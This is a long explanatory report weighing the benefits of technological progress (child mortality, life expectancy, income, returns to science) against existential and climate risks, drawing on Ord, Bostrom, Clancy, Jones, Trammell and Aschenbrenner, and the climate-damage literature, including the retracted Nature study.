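# Is technological progress a net benefit to humanity once existential and climate risk are counted?

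## Which claim about progress is being judged

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do, whoever owns or directs it. Over the past two centuries it has brought most of humanity longer lives, better health and higher incomes. It has also enabled people to warm the climate by burning fossil fuels and to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, and many researchers expect engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to add larger dangers. Economists, philosophers and global risk researchers disagree about whether progress is still a net benefit once those dangers are counted. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people who defend or attack "progress" often have different claims in mind.

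A net benefit is a benefit compared with some alternative, and the word "progress" leaves the alternative open. At least four claims are in circulation:

1. Technology has made human life better up to now.
2. Continued progress is better than standing still.
3. Faster progress is better than slower progress.
4. A particular technology, such as advanced AI, is worth the risk that comes with it.

Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. Records of life expectancy, child mortality and income bear directly on the claim about the past, but they are a poor guide to technologies that nobody has built yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is a good reason to expect it to survive them for another century. No such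 record exists for the dangers that people are now creating.

One can therefore accept the claim about the past and reject the claim for speed. The philosopher Toby Ord shows how in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He uses curves, but invented numbers give the same result. Suppose that quality of life scores 10, 11, 12 and 13 over four decades, and then humanity invents a weapon that kills everyone. If a burst of research moves all of civilisation one decade ahead at the start, quality of life begins at 11 and the weapon arrives a decade early. The total falls from 46 to 36 because the decade that would have scored 10 is skipped. If an asteroid kills everyone on a fixed date instead, the same burst gives scores of 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the total rises to 50. In both cases each decade is better than the one before, so the historical record at any point before the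 end would show only improvement.

Ord's result depends on what eventually ends humanity, which histories of progress rarely discuss, and it assumes that dangerous and protective knowledge advance together. Ord does not conclude that faster progress is bad, and the result does not settle whether progress is better than standing still. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, answers "no" when asked whether technology's dangers mean that progress should stop. Some technologies reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies, and an attempt to halt all progress would probably fail and might cause conflict. Stopping invention would also leave existing nuclear arsenals in place. Yet Bostrom thinks it sensible to stop or delay biological weapons, so approving of progress in general does not settle whether any particular technology should be pursued.

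### The camps

Progress studies is a movement that wants to understand what drives technological and economic progress, and to have more of it. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* describes it as a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists with a field of study at its centre. Its leading figures include the economist Tyler Cowen and Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute. The movement's core conviction is that material progress leads to human progress, as Crawford puts it in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, which published it, Crawford adds that progress has slowed over roughly the last fifty years. He also says that it is fragile, since most inventive periods in history were short and died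 out.

The existential-risk school, which includes Bostrom and Ord, agrees about the past but worries about the future. It overlaps with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight, and with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (EA/XR is effective altruism and existential risk), Crawford (2021) pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both sides think the trip is good and that going faster would be better as long as the car doesn't crash. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants a firmer grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates, and perhaps wants to brake. The progress-studies side thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to accelerate first and work on steering second.

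A reader of Crawford's post changed the image in a way that explains much of the disagreement. On a holiday road trip, time is short and missing the last stop matters little, but for people moving away for good, arriving at all matters far more than arriving early. The same reader listed ways to resist this conclusion. One, which the reader connected with Cowen, is to think extinction within about a thousand years is nearly certain whatever anyone does. There would then be little long future to protect, and growth in the meantime would count for more.

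The two sides agree on some practical measures. Crawford accepts short moratoria in a field while researchers work out its safety problems, and both camps like far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. Collier's friends in effective altruism want the lamps to protect against engineered pandemics, while Crawford wants them to eliminate ordinary respiratory disease. The two sides disagree more sharply about probabilities. Crawford reports that many in progress studies refuse to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe because too much about it is unknown. Collier concedes that such numbers can make an argument seem more rigorous than it is, but replies that the arguments concern technologies that already exist and their next few years or decades. Even without stating a probability, anyone who builds or bans a dangerous technology acts as if the risk were below or above some threshold.

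The case for progress can also become true by definition. Crawford, in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, admits that progress brings costs and risks but denies any trade-off with safety, because safety is part of progress. If that is a definition, a disaster can never count against progress, because whatever led to it was not progress. Ord notes the same possibility and observes that someone would still have to find out whether more research or more output would do good. Defining progress as growth in know-how, good or bad, leaves open whether it is a net benefit.

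Ecological economists treat the economy as part of a finite biosphere, which supplies its energy and materials and receives its waste. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, a prominent advocate of degrowth, argues that rich countries should deliberately use less energy and fewer materials while protecting people's welfare. Degrowth aims to reduce the volume of production, so a supporter can welcome better solar panels and still want total output to shrink. Crawford sees the spread of such ideas as a sign that the public no longer understands what technology has done for it.

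Finally, a small group of economists models the problem mathematically. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes a trade-off between growth and survival and calculates how much risk is worth taking. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that this trade-off is usually an illusion, because a richer society spends more on safety and passes through each dangerous stage faster. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) concludes that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

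### The basic quantities

**Expected value** is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bostrom (2026) applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 years, compared with 40 years without it. Building it gives the longer expected life until the chance of death reaches about 97%. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on controversial assumptions that people would live 1,400 years, that each year counts equally, and that people not yet born can be left out.

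Most dangers persist for many years. The **hazard rate** is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In one of Jones's examples, the rate is 1% a year for 40 years. The chance of surviving all 40 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. This is higher than the 60% found by subtracting 1 percentage point a year, because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived until then. At the same rate, the chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner care so much about whether the rate eventually falls towards zero. If it stays above some fixed positive level, however low, catastrophe is certain in the end. Whether danger builds up with time (state risk) or comes once with each new technology (transition risk) matters mainly for the question of how fast technology should advance.

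**Discounting** reduces the weight given to future benefits and harms for each year until they occur. At 3% a year, a loss a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today, while at 1% it counts for more than a third. People discount for at least two reasons, which are easily confused. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less. The present generation may also simply care less about what comes later, which economists call pure time preference. In the four-decade example above, a pure time preference of 8% a year is enough to make the hurried path rank higher, even after counting the early extinction. Ord finds it troubling to rest the case for progress on such impatience, and probably few of its advocates would be happy to do so.

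The **declining value of extra consumption** means that a thousand dollars matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. The risk aversion coefficient, gamma, measures how fast the value declines. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if gamma is 1 and to a quarter if gamma is 2. If gamma is above 1, there is also a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life. Jones scores extinction at zero and, with gamma at 2, a year of life in the United States today at 6. Infinite wealth would raise that score only to 7, so the most that growth could add is small compared with what extinction would take away. With gamma at 1 there is no ceiling, and far more risk is worth taking. Jones supposes an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year at an annual extinction risk of 1%. With gamma at 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption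 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With gamma at 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a risk of 4%.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can kill billions without being existential if humanity can still recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. A war that killed 99% of today's roughly eight billion people would leave about 80 million, whose descendants might rebuild, but extinction would rule out any future generations.

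Researchers disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe, and this affects how progress compares with standing still. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, whatever the hazard rates and even if people go on living tolerably, because humanity would never reach the far better condition that advanced technology could make possible. Someone who would be content with a million years of healthy, comfortable, unchanging life has no reason to accept that definition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require a loss of welfare as complete as extinction, so under their definition, whether a permanent halt would lead to catastrophe depends on the evidence.

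### The order of the steps

The report first covers what technology has delivered so far, because the value people place on further gains depends on the level they have already reached, and with gamma at 2 that level makes a large difference. It then covers climate change, which is already under way and has the most data. Climate change also raises, in a manageable form, the problem of how much weight to give unlikely but very bad outcomes. The evidence on engineered pandemics and advanced AI is much thinner, so estimates of those dangers are better read after that problem has been introduced.

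We can weigh progress only after establishing the gains and the probabilities, and it makes sense to do so for people now alive before adding future generations. Bostrom's most conservative figure for the lives that Earth could still support is 10<sup>16</sup>, more than a million times the present population. Counting those lives makes two centuries of rising living standards almost negligible by comparison. Anyone who doubts that possible future people count in this way should be able to see the verdict without them.

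How fast to develop technology, and whether to advance some technologies while holding others back, dep ends on both assessments. A further question is whether a catastrophe would also justify condemning capitalism, the economic system behind much of modern technology. That question comes late because blaming a system for a disaster requires some view of whether another system would have avoided it.

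## Counting what technology has delivered so far

Death rates are a starting point for testing whether technology has made human life better. Researchers have reconstructed them for much of the world back to about 1800. In that year about 43 of every 100 children died before the age of five. By 2023 fewer than 4 did, according to DataHub's *A History of Global Living Conditions*, which republishes estimates from the research site Our World in Data. The early figures are uncertain, but women then had five to seven children on average, so parents probably lost two or three of them, according to Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018). By 1950 the richest countries had cut the rate below 5%, while across much of Africa and Asia about one child in three still died. Child mortality has since fallen a great deal in every region.

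The decline in child mortality has slowed. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024. The death rate is 60% lower than in 1990, but it fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 and by only 1.5% a year after that.

No country had a life expectancy above 40 years in the early nineteenth century (Roser, *Twice as long*, 2018). The world average rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, and people of all ages now live longer, not only children (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy*, 2025). Famines, epidemics and a genocide have caused large drops along the way. The average fell to 70.9 years during the Covid-19 pandemic and reached 73.3 in 2024, according to United Nations figures reported in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*. The separate Global Burden of Disease study gives similar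 estimates for 2023, with 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men (Daily Sabah, *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*, 2025).

Sustained income growth began long after invention did. Between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, incomes in Britain and Sweden barely grew, even though Europeans acquired the printing press in those centuries. Over the past 200 years they have grown by about 1.5% a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). At that rate, incomes double in under 50 years and are nearly 20 times higher after 200. Clancy (2024) calculates in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that average world income per person rose from $5,760 in 1970 to $16,552 in 2019, at 2017 prices.

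Food has become more plentiful too. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's supply at roughly 2,200 calories per person per day in 1961 and close to 3,000 in recent years. According to the international disaster database EM-DAT, natural disasters killed several hundred thousand people a year on average in the 1920s and 1930s and tens of thousands a year in recent decades, although the population has roughly quadrupled. The early disaster records are patchy, and one great drought or flood can account for most of a decade's deaths.

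### How much of this is due to technology

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining why growth began and then continued. His explanation depends on two kinds of what he calls useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions that work, such as a recipe or a technical drawing, and propositional knowledge is an understanding of why they work. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors had mostly prescriptive knowledge, so they could not easily tell which improvements were possible. Some wasted years on alchemy and perpetual motion, and each discovery led to few others.

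In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries scientists began to insist on exact measurement and on experiments that others could repeat. Knowledge of why things work and practical know-how then began to improve each other. Research on air pressure and vacuums helped engineers to build better steam engines, and steelmaking improved once people understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. The Nobel Prize paper also describes a practical discovery that lacked an explanation. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis realised that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not say why. He might have persuaded other doctors sooner if he had been able to show them the bacteria.

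Mokyr thinks knowledge alone was not enough. Britain came first partly because it had many skilled artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a product that sold. New technology also creates losers, who try to block it. Parliament gave competing interests a place to bargain and privileged groups fewer chances to obstruct change. Because Mokyr's account includes institutions, historians who put the state first disagree with Mokyr mainly about emphasis.

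The case for giving public action more credit is strongest in health. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from UN IGME, the United Nations group that produces the official estimates, attributes the fall since 1990 to decades of investment in immunisation, basic health services, newborn care and nutrition. Vaccines are a technology, but somebody has to pay for them and get them to children. Vaccines are made in much the same way everywhere, yet UNICEF finds that the death rate among young children is 57 times higher in the worst-off country than in the best-off. Countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict have a quarter of the world's births but half of its deaths among children under five. Differences in technical knowledge alone could hardly explain such large gaps.

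People now live longer on a given income than they used to, so rising incomes cannot be the whole explanation for longer lives. This suggests that better knowledge also helped. World life expectancy in 2019 was 72.8 years, which the United States had reached by about 1976. But on Clancy's figures, the world's average income in 2019 was only between half and two-thirds of the American level of the 1970s. Clancy also cites work by the health economist Dean Jamison and colleagues, who estimated how much of the fall in child deaths came from higher incomes, female education and more doctors. They labelled the remaining 68% to 80% "technical progress". As Clancy points out, that label covers everything not explained by the other three factors. It would include, for example, the effect of a government running its vaccination campaigns better.

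There may be no correct percentage of these gains to credit to technology, because taking away either vaccines or the clinics that deliver them, for example, would remove most of the benefit. It is safer to conclude that improvements on this scale required both new knowledge and people and institutions able to use it. How much of the fall in poverty to credit to capitalism and how much to governments is a separate dispute, which matters for judging the economic system.

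### How economists value the gains

Income statistics miss much of what people have gained. A course of antibiotics may save a life, but national accounts record only its price. In a 2005 paper that Clancy quotes, the economist William Nordhaus concluded that improvements in life expectancy were worth about as much as all other consumption goods and services. By that estimate, counting only income would leave out about half of the benefit.

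In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) compare an economy's total spending on innovation with the growth that follows, so they don't have to trace the effects of each invention. For example, if a country spends 2.5% of its output on research for one year, and output is 1% higher in every later year as a result, the gain at a 5% discount rate is worth 20% of one year's output, or eight times the cost. Jones and Summers find a return of more than $4 per dollar even if innovation spending accounts for only a minority of growth, and of more than $20 once they include benefits such as better health.

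Innovators keep very little of this. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that they captured about 2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. This is an average, and some innovations are worth more to their owners than to society. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize with Mokyr, built a model in which companies overtake one another with better products. A company that takes over a market with a slightly better product collects all of its rival's profit, while society gains only the slight improvement. But society can also gain more than the owner does, because later inventors build on an innovation after its owner has stopped profiting from it. Which effect is larger varies by market.

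Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy when the report appeared, makes the most detailed attempt to put income and health on one scale. Clancy imagines that all scientific research stops for a year and then resumes, and asks what people would lose.

Clancy estimates that technological progress adds about 1% a year to incomes in the leading economies. About 24% of patents cite scientific papers directly, and these are worth roughly a quarter more than the average patent, so they represent 30% of the value of new technology. Another 50% of that value draws on science indirectly. Clancy assumes that a year without science would cost half of the progress in the first group and a fifth in the second. Together, these losses equal a quarter of all technological progress (15% plus 10%), so incomes would be 0.25% lower in every later year.

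Clancy first credits science with half of the gains in life expectancy. The other half comes from economic growth, which is itself partly due to science, so science's total share rises to 56%. A year without science would therefore set health back by about seven months.

A discovery takes about 20 years to become a usable technology in a rich country, and about another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. Clancy discounts gains by 2% for each year of delay, to reflect uncertainty rather than impatience. Each year there is some chance that the world will change so much, perhaps through advanced AI, that past trends become useless for prediction. At that rate, a gain 74 years away counts for a little over a fifth of the same gain today.

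The last step is to measure income and health in a common unit. Clancy uses the logarithmic case, with gamma at 1, in which a 1% rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor people. A year of healthy life is worth 2 units, as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for one year.

The income part of the estimate counts a 1% rise in one person's income for one year as 0.01 units. If ten billion people each have 0.25% more income, they gain 25 million units a year. After the delay and discounting, all the years from the seventy-fifth onwards count for about 11 years at full weight, which gives 275 million units. The world spends about $357 billion a year on basic science, so each dollar produces about 0.00077 units. A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 raises that person's income by one part in 50,000, or 0.00002 units, so the dollar spent on science does nearly 39 times as much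 good.

Clancy's computer model also gives 39 for income. Better health adds 25, and combining longer lives with higher incomes adds 5, for a total of 69. Clancy rounds this to 70 in the summary and settles on about 60 in the closing discussion, after considering cases in which science also makes biological attacks more likely.

The multiple depends on the person chosen for comparison. On the same scale, a dollar does 70 times as much good for someone who lives on about $700 a year as for someone on $50,000, so cash for the very poorest people would do about as well as science. The multiple also depends on assumptions about health far in the future. In a simpler version of the model, a lost year of science permanently slows population growth, and the multiple rises to 331. The lower figure comes from assuming that medical progress gradually tapers off and that the number of births stays the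 same. Clancy prefers these assumptions because they fit population forecasts better. Science doesn't look like a poor investment in either version, but the fivefold range is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

### The costs already paid

Other people receive most of the benefit of an innovation and bear much of the harm. Mokyr (2023), in *Economic Progress and its Discontents*, calls harms that appear later "bite-back" and argues that they make measured growth too high. For instance, cheap sugar caused an epidemic of tooth decay, and the national accounts recorded the dentists' work as extra output.

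The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) makes a sharper version of the criticism. It argues that the usual measures of progress leave out effects that arrive late or indirectly. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound in petrol stopped engines from knocking. The last country to ban leaded petrol did so in 2021. *Development in Progress* cites estimates that lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 alone, that asbestos still kills about 255,000 people a year, and that pollution of all kinds causes 9 million early deaths a year, or 16% of all deaths.

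These harms are enormous, but the life expectancy figures already include them. A rise in death rates from any cause lowers life expectancy, so subtracting pollution deaths from the historical gain counts them twice. The figures also include the two world wars, in which industrial weapons and transport helped to kill well over 70 million people, and life expectancy still doubled.

The fall in child mortality since 1800 now saves more than five times as many lives each year as pollution takes. About 130 million children are born each year, and at the death rates of 1800 some 56 million of them would die before the age of five. The actual number is about 5 million. A child who dies also loses more years of life than most victims of heart disease. Modern technology does not cause all of the pollution, either. Namma KPSC's *World Health Statistics Report 2026* (2026), a summary of World Health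 Organization figures, puts deaths from air pollution at 6.6 million a year and the number of people who still rely on polluting cooking fuels at 2 billion. Many of those people would be healthier with more technology.

The objection is much stronger where the harm does not show up as a death. A child whose intelligence suffers from lead poisoning may still live to 80. These measures also leave out other species. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, and many of them live in crowded sheds that modern feed, breeding and drugs made possible. Someone who gives great weight to animal suffering could agree that technology has improved human life and still think its total effect has been bad.

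Some inventions bring both benefit and harm. The Haber-Bosch process uses nitrogen from the air to make ammonia for fertiliser. By 2000 half of the nutrients in the world's crops depended on it, according to Mokyr, who sees no other way farmers could have fed the growing population. The process also allowed Germany to keep making explosives after August 1914. Fertiliser runoff feeds blooms of algae, which create "dead zones" in coastal waters. The one in the Gulf of Mexico covered a record 8,776 square miles in 2017.

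Delayed harm is the hardest problem for any such account. Builders used asbestos as a miracle material for decades before doctors recognised the full danger in the 1960s. The Consilience Project maintains that such cases are typical and just easier to see than the rest. A list of known disasters cannot show how common the hidden ones are, but it does show that harms can take decades to appear, so the accounts are least complete for the newest technologies. Life expectancy also leaves out harm that has yet to begin, because the 2023 figure of 73 years is how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed. Climate change is an example, since most of the warming from today's emissions will affect people in later decades.

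### Why the past does not settle the other claims

Technology has so far made life much better for human beings. The figures that show this are weaker evidence on whether continued progress is better than standing still, because existing inventions would remain if new ones stopped. UNICEF expects 27.3 million children under five to die by 2030 on current trends. If every country had the death rates of rich countries, the number would be 9.9 million, so nearly two-thirds of these deaths are preventable with methods that rich countries already use. New inventions might make those methods cheaper and easier to spread, but much of the next improvement in child survival does not depend on them.

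Mokyr believes that halting technological progress would be far riskier than continuing it. He thinks governments probably won't agree to give up fossil fuels, so the best hope is a cheaper, cleaner source of energy. This may well be right, but it is an argument about energy and diplomacy, and its strength doesn't depend on past gains such as how far child mortality has fallen.

Clancy measures the value of an average year of science and assumes that extra science would be worth about the same, but it might be worth less if researchers pursue the best ideas first. Benefits can also spread more slowly than dangers. A new medicine may take half a century to reach the average person, while an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

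Averages are even less useful for judging a single technology, since those for the past two centuries combine the effects of both vaccines and leaded petrol. As in Ord's example, a catastrophe also would not show up in the record before it happened. The world has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without a war that ended civilisation. Even if the risk of such a war had been 0.5% a year throughout, the chance of getting this far would have been about two in three.

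## Estimating what climate change will cost

To estimate the future harm from climate change, researchers have to work out how far temperatures will rise and how much each degree will cost. The cost is much harder to establish, and published estimates of what one degree does to the world economy differ by a factor of ten or more.

The world was about 1.47°C warmer in the first nine months of 2026 than before industrialisation, according to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026). Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) checks their progress every year, and in October 2026 it concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) reports that current policies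 lead to 2.8°C this century, with more warming afterwards, and that countries' own plans lead to 2.6°C if carried out in full. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the UNEP report, puts the figure at 2.1°C if countries also meet their net-zero targets. Warming could be higher than any of these figures, because UNEP normally gives a level that has about a one-in-three chance of being exceeded.

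Emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Every five years of emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. In the best case that UNEP still considers feasible, temperatures peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, while countries' new plans would cut them by 11–15% by then. Most of the progress so far is due to technology, since solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of a decade ago.

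### How a damage function is built

A damage function is a formula that turns a rise in global temperature into a loss of economic output or welfare. In a simple version, the percentage of output lost equals a constant times the square of the warming. If the constant is 0.3, 1°C of warming costs 0.3% of output, 3°C costs 2.7% and 6°C costs 10.8%. Nobody has observed a modern economy on a planet 4°C warmer, so the formula's estimates for high levels of warming are largely assumptions.

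The economist William Nordhaus built the first of these functions by adding up estimates for separate sectors such as farming, health and energy. In 1991 he put the loss from 3°C of warming at 1–2% of world output and called the figure an "informed hunch", according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*. Readers can see what such a function assumes about harvests or coastlines, but any harm that nobody has studied counts as zero. Low damage estimates can also justify surprisingly high levels of warming. The slides for Nordhaus's 2018 Nobel lecture showed 4°C as the economic optimum, according to the magazine OpenMind.

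In the 2010s economists began instead to estimate damage from data on whole economies. They compare each country's output in its warmer and cooler years. Hot countries differ from cold ones in many ways besides temperature, so they remove the effects of anything that stays constant within a country, such as its geography, and anything that affects all countries in the same year, such as an oil crisis. The remaining variation shows, for example, whether India did worse than usual in a year when it was hotter than usual. These studies typically find that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1–3%.

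The older method removes whatever all countries share in a given year, including the effects of a hot year for the whole planet. Suppose that unusually warm oceans bring storms and droughts that cost every country 3% of its output, and that a heatwave costs one country another 1%. The older method would capture only the 1%.

### A much larger estimate

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) estimates the shared part, using two sets of records that cover 43 countries from 1860 to 2019 and 173 countries from 1960 to 2019. Bilal and Känzig predicted each year's global temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier. They treated the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures as a "shock" and followed output for ten years after each one. They used shocks because temperature and output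 have both risen over time, so comparing them directly would show little about cause. Volcanic eruptions, solar cycles and El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, all cause such shocks.

A temperature shock scaled up to 1°C lowers world output per person by 14% after six years in the broader records, with a 95% confidence interval of 6–22%. In the longer records, the peak loss is 18%. The planet stays about half a degree warmer for years after the shock and then cools, so a permanent 1°C rise should do more harm. Bilal and Känzig divide the accumulated output loss by the accumulated warming and get a long-run loss of over 20% per degree. Applying the same procedure to each country's own temperature gives a loss of about 3%, in line with earlier research. About half of the global effect comes from extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature more closely than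 local temperature.

They put these results into a standard growth model in which the world reaches 3°C by 2100, about two degrees more than in 2024 by their reckoning. Output per person in 2100 is then 53% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a confidence interval of 29–77%. The social cost of carbon, the total present and future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is more than $1,200, with an interval of $399 to $2,015. Lazarus (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, slides discussing an early draft of their paper, cites lower estimates of $51 from a US government working group and $185 from an influential 2022 assessment. Cutting emissions costs about $80 a tonne on average. If the social cost is $1,200 a tonne, a large country such as the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did.

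The estimate changed considerably between drafts. In November 2024 Bilal and Känzig put the loss at 12% per degree and the cost of carbon at $1,367. The published version has a much larger loss per degree but a somewhat lower cost of carbon, so both figures depend heavily on modelling choices as well as on the historical data. The results also imply that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig say nobody noticed this loss because it built up in small steps, hidden by ordinary economic ups and downs. That is possible, but nobody can check it against a world that did not warm.

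### Can the past reveal the damage at all?

The main dispute over the larger estimate is whether natural warm spells resemble climate change. The temperature shocks in the data are typically 0.1–0.2°C, so the figure for a whole degree scales up their effects several times. Natural warm spells also bring other changes, such as El Niño's shifts in rainfall, so a tenth of a degree from El Niño may do more harm than a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. Bilal and Känzig report similar results when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

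In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) reran that study and two earlier ones. Curtin reports that the results from the 173-country records, which determine the headline cost of carbon, are sensitive to El Niño and to the choice of long-run controls. The results from the older records are more robust, but those records leave out many of the countries most exposed to the climate.

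Their larger claim is that no method can determine the size of the damage from historical data. The effect of heat differs between countries and changes as a country grows richer. El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature, but output tends to rise in El Salvador's warmer years and fall in Iraq's. If economists let the effect vary for every country and period, they have too little data to estimate it. If they assume one effect for all of them, a few unusual events can determine the result. Removing six of more than 6,000 observations from a well-known 2015 study by Marshall Burke and colleagues weakens its estimated effect by about a quarter. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's post-Soviet collapse in a cold one, and both events affect the model's predictions for the United States.

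Pielke (2026), in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, goes further and argues that climate and output have no overall relationship, because nobody experiences an average temperature. This seems too strong. Warming may act through local causes, but world output in 2100 will still be higher or lower than it would have been without warming, and that difference is real even if we cannot estimate it from past data. Curtin and Burgess do not claim that warming is economically harmless, and Jabusch makes the same point against readers who took their paper as evidence that the effect is weak.

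Other economists have been wary of the larger estimate for narrower reasons. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review of recent research, leaves it out because other causes that change over time are harder to rule out with a single series of global temperatures. In *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, an assessment from the EDHEC Climate Institute, Owen and Schneider place it at the upper end of the literature, with a loss of 45% at 3°C. They accept that local studies may miss shocks that spread through trade and supply chains, but object that a single global number doesn't show which regions and industries suffer. The institute produces regional damage maps from local temperatures and has no plans to change its methods.

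The range is wide, and there is no reliable way to choose a point within it. The 3% figure excludes shared damage by design, so it may well be too low. The 20% figure includes shared damage but perhaps also harm that greenhouse warming would not cause. Both methods extrapolate from small, temporary changes. The true cost could be higher than either estimate if the climate system passes a threshold, but people could reduce it by adapting more than they have in the past.

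### The retracted *Nature* study

A prominent estimate published in *Nature* in April 2024 was later retracted. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) used four decades of data from about 1,600 regions to project that mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. The projected loss reached 62% by 2100, according to Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*. A network of central banks and financial supervisors built the results into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

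Three outside researchers then found errors in the economic data for Uzbekistan between 1995 and 1999. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. They also argued that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so the study's 1,600 regions provide much less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated regions would. The authors corrected the data, added controls and allowed for the links between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new projected loss for mid-century as 17%, or $32 trillion a year, still about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. In December 2025 the authors retracted the paper and said they would submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate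 change* (2025).

The small drop from 19% to 17% does not show that the original method was sound, because the authors changed their method as well as the data. The fall from 62% to 23% is more informative because it shows that a few years of bad data from one country accounted for more than half of a projection for the whole world.

### Richer but damaged

Even very large losses may leave people better off than they are today, because economists measure the loss against a future in which incomes keep growing. If income per person grows by 2% a year from 2026, it will reach about 4.3 times its 2026 level in 2100, or about 2.2 times after a 50% loss. At 1.5% growth, the multiples are about 3.0 and 1.5. The table gives these multiples for a wider range of cases. The 6% loss corresponds to the older method with two more degrees of warming, while 29% and 77% are the ends of Bilal and Känzig's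 interval.

| Loss in 2100 | 2% growth | 1.5% growth | 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 6% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 29% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 77% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

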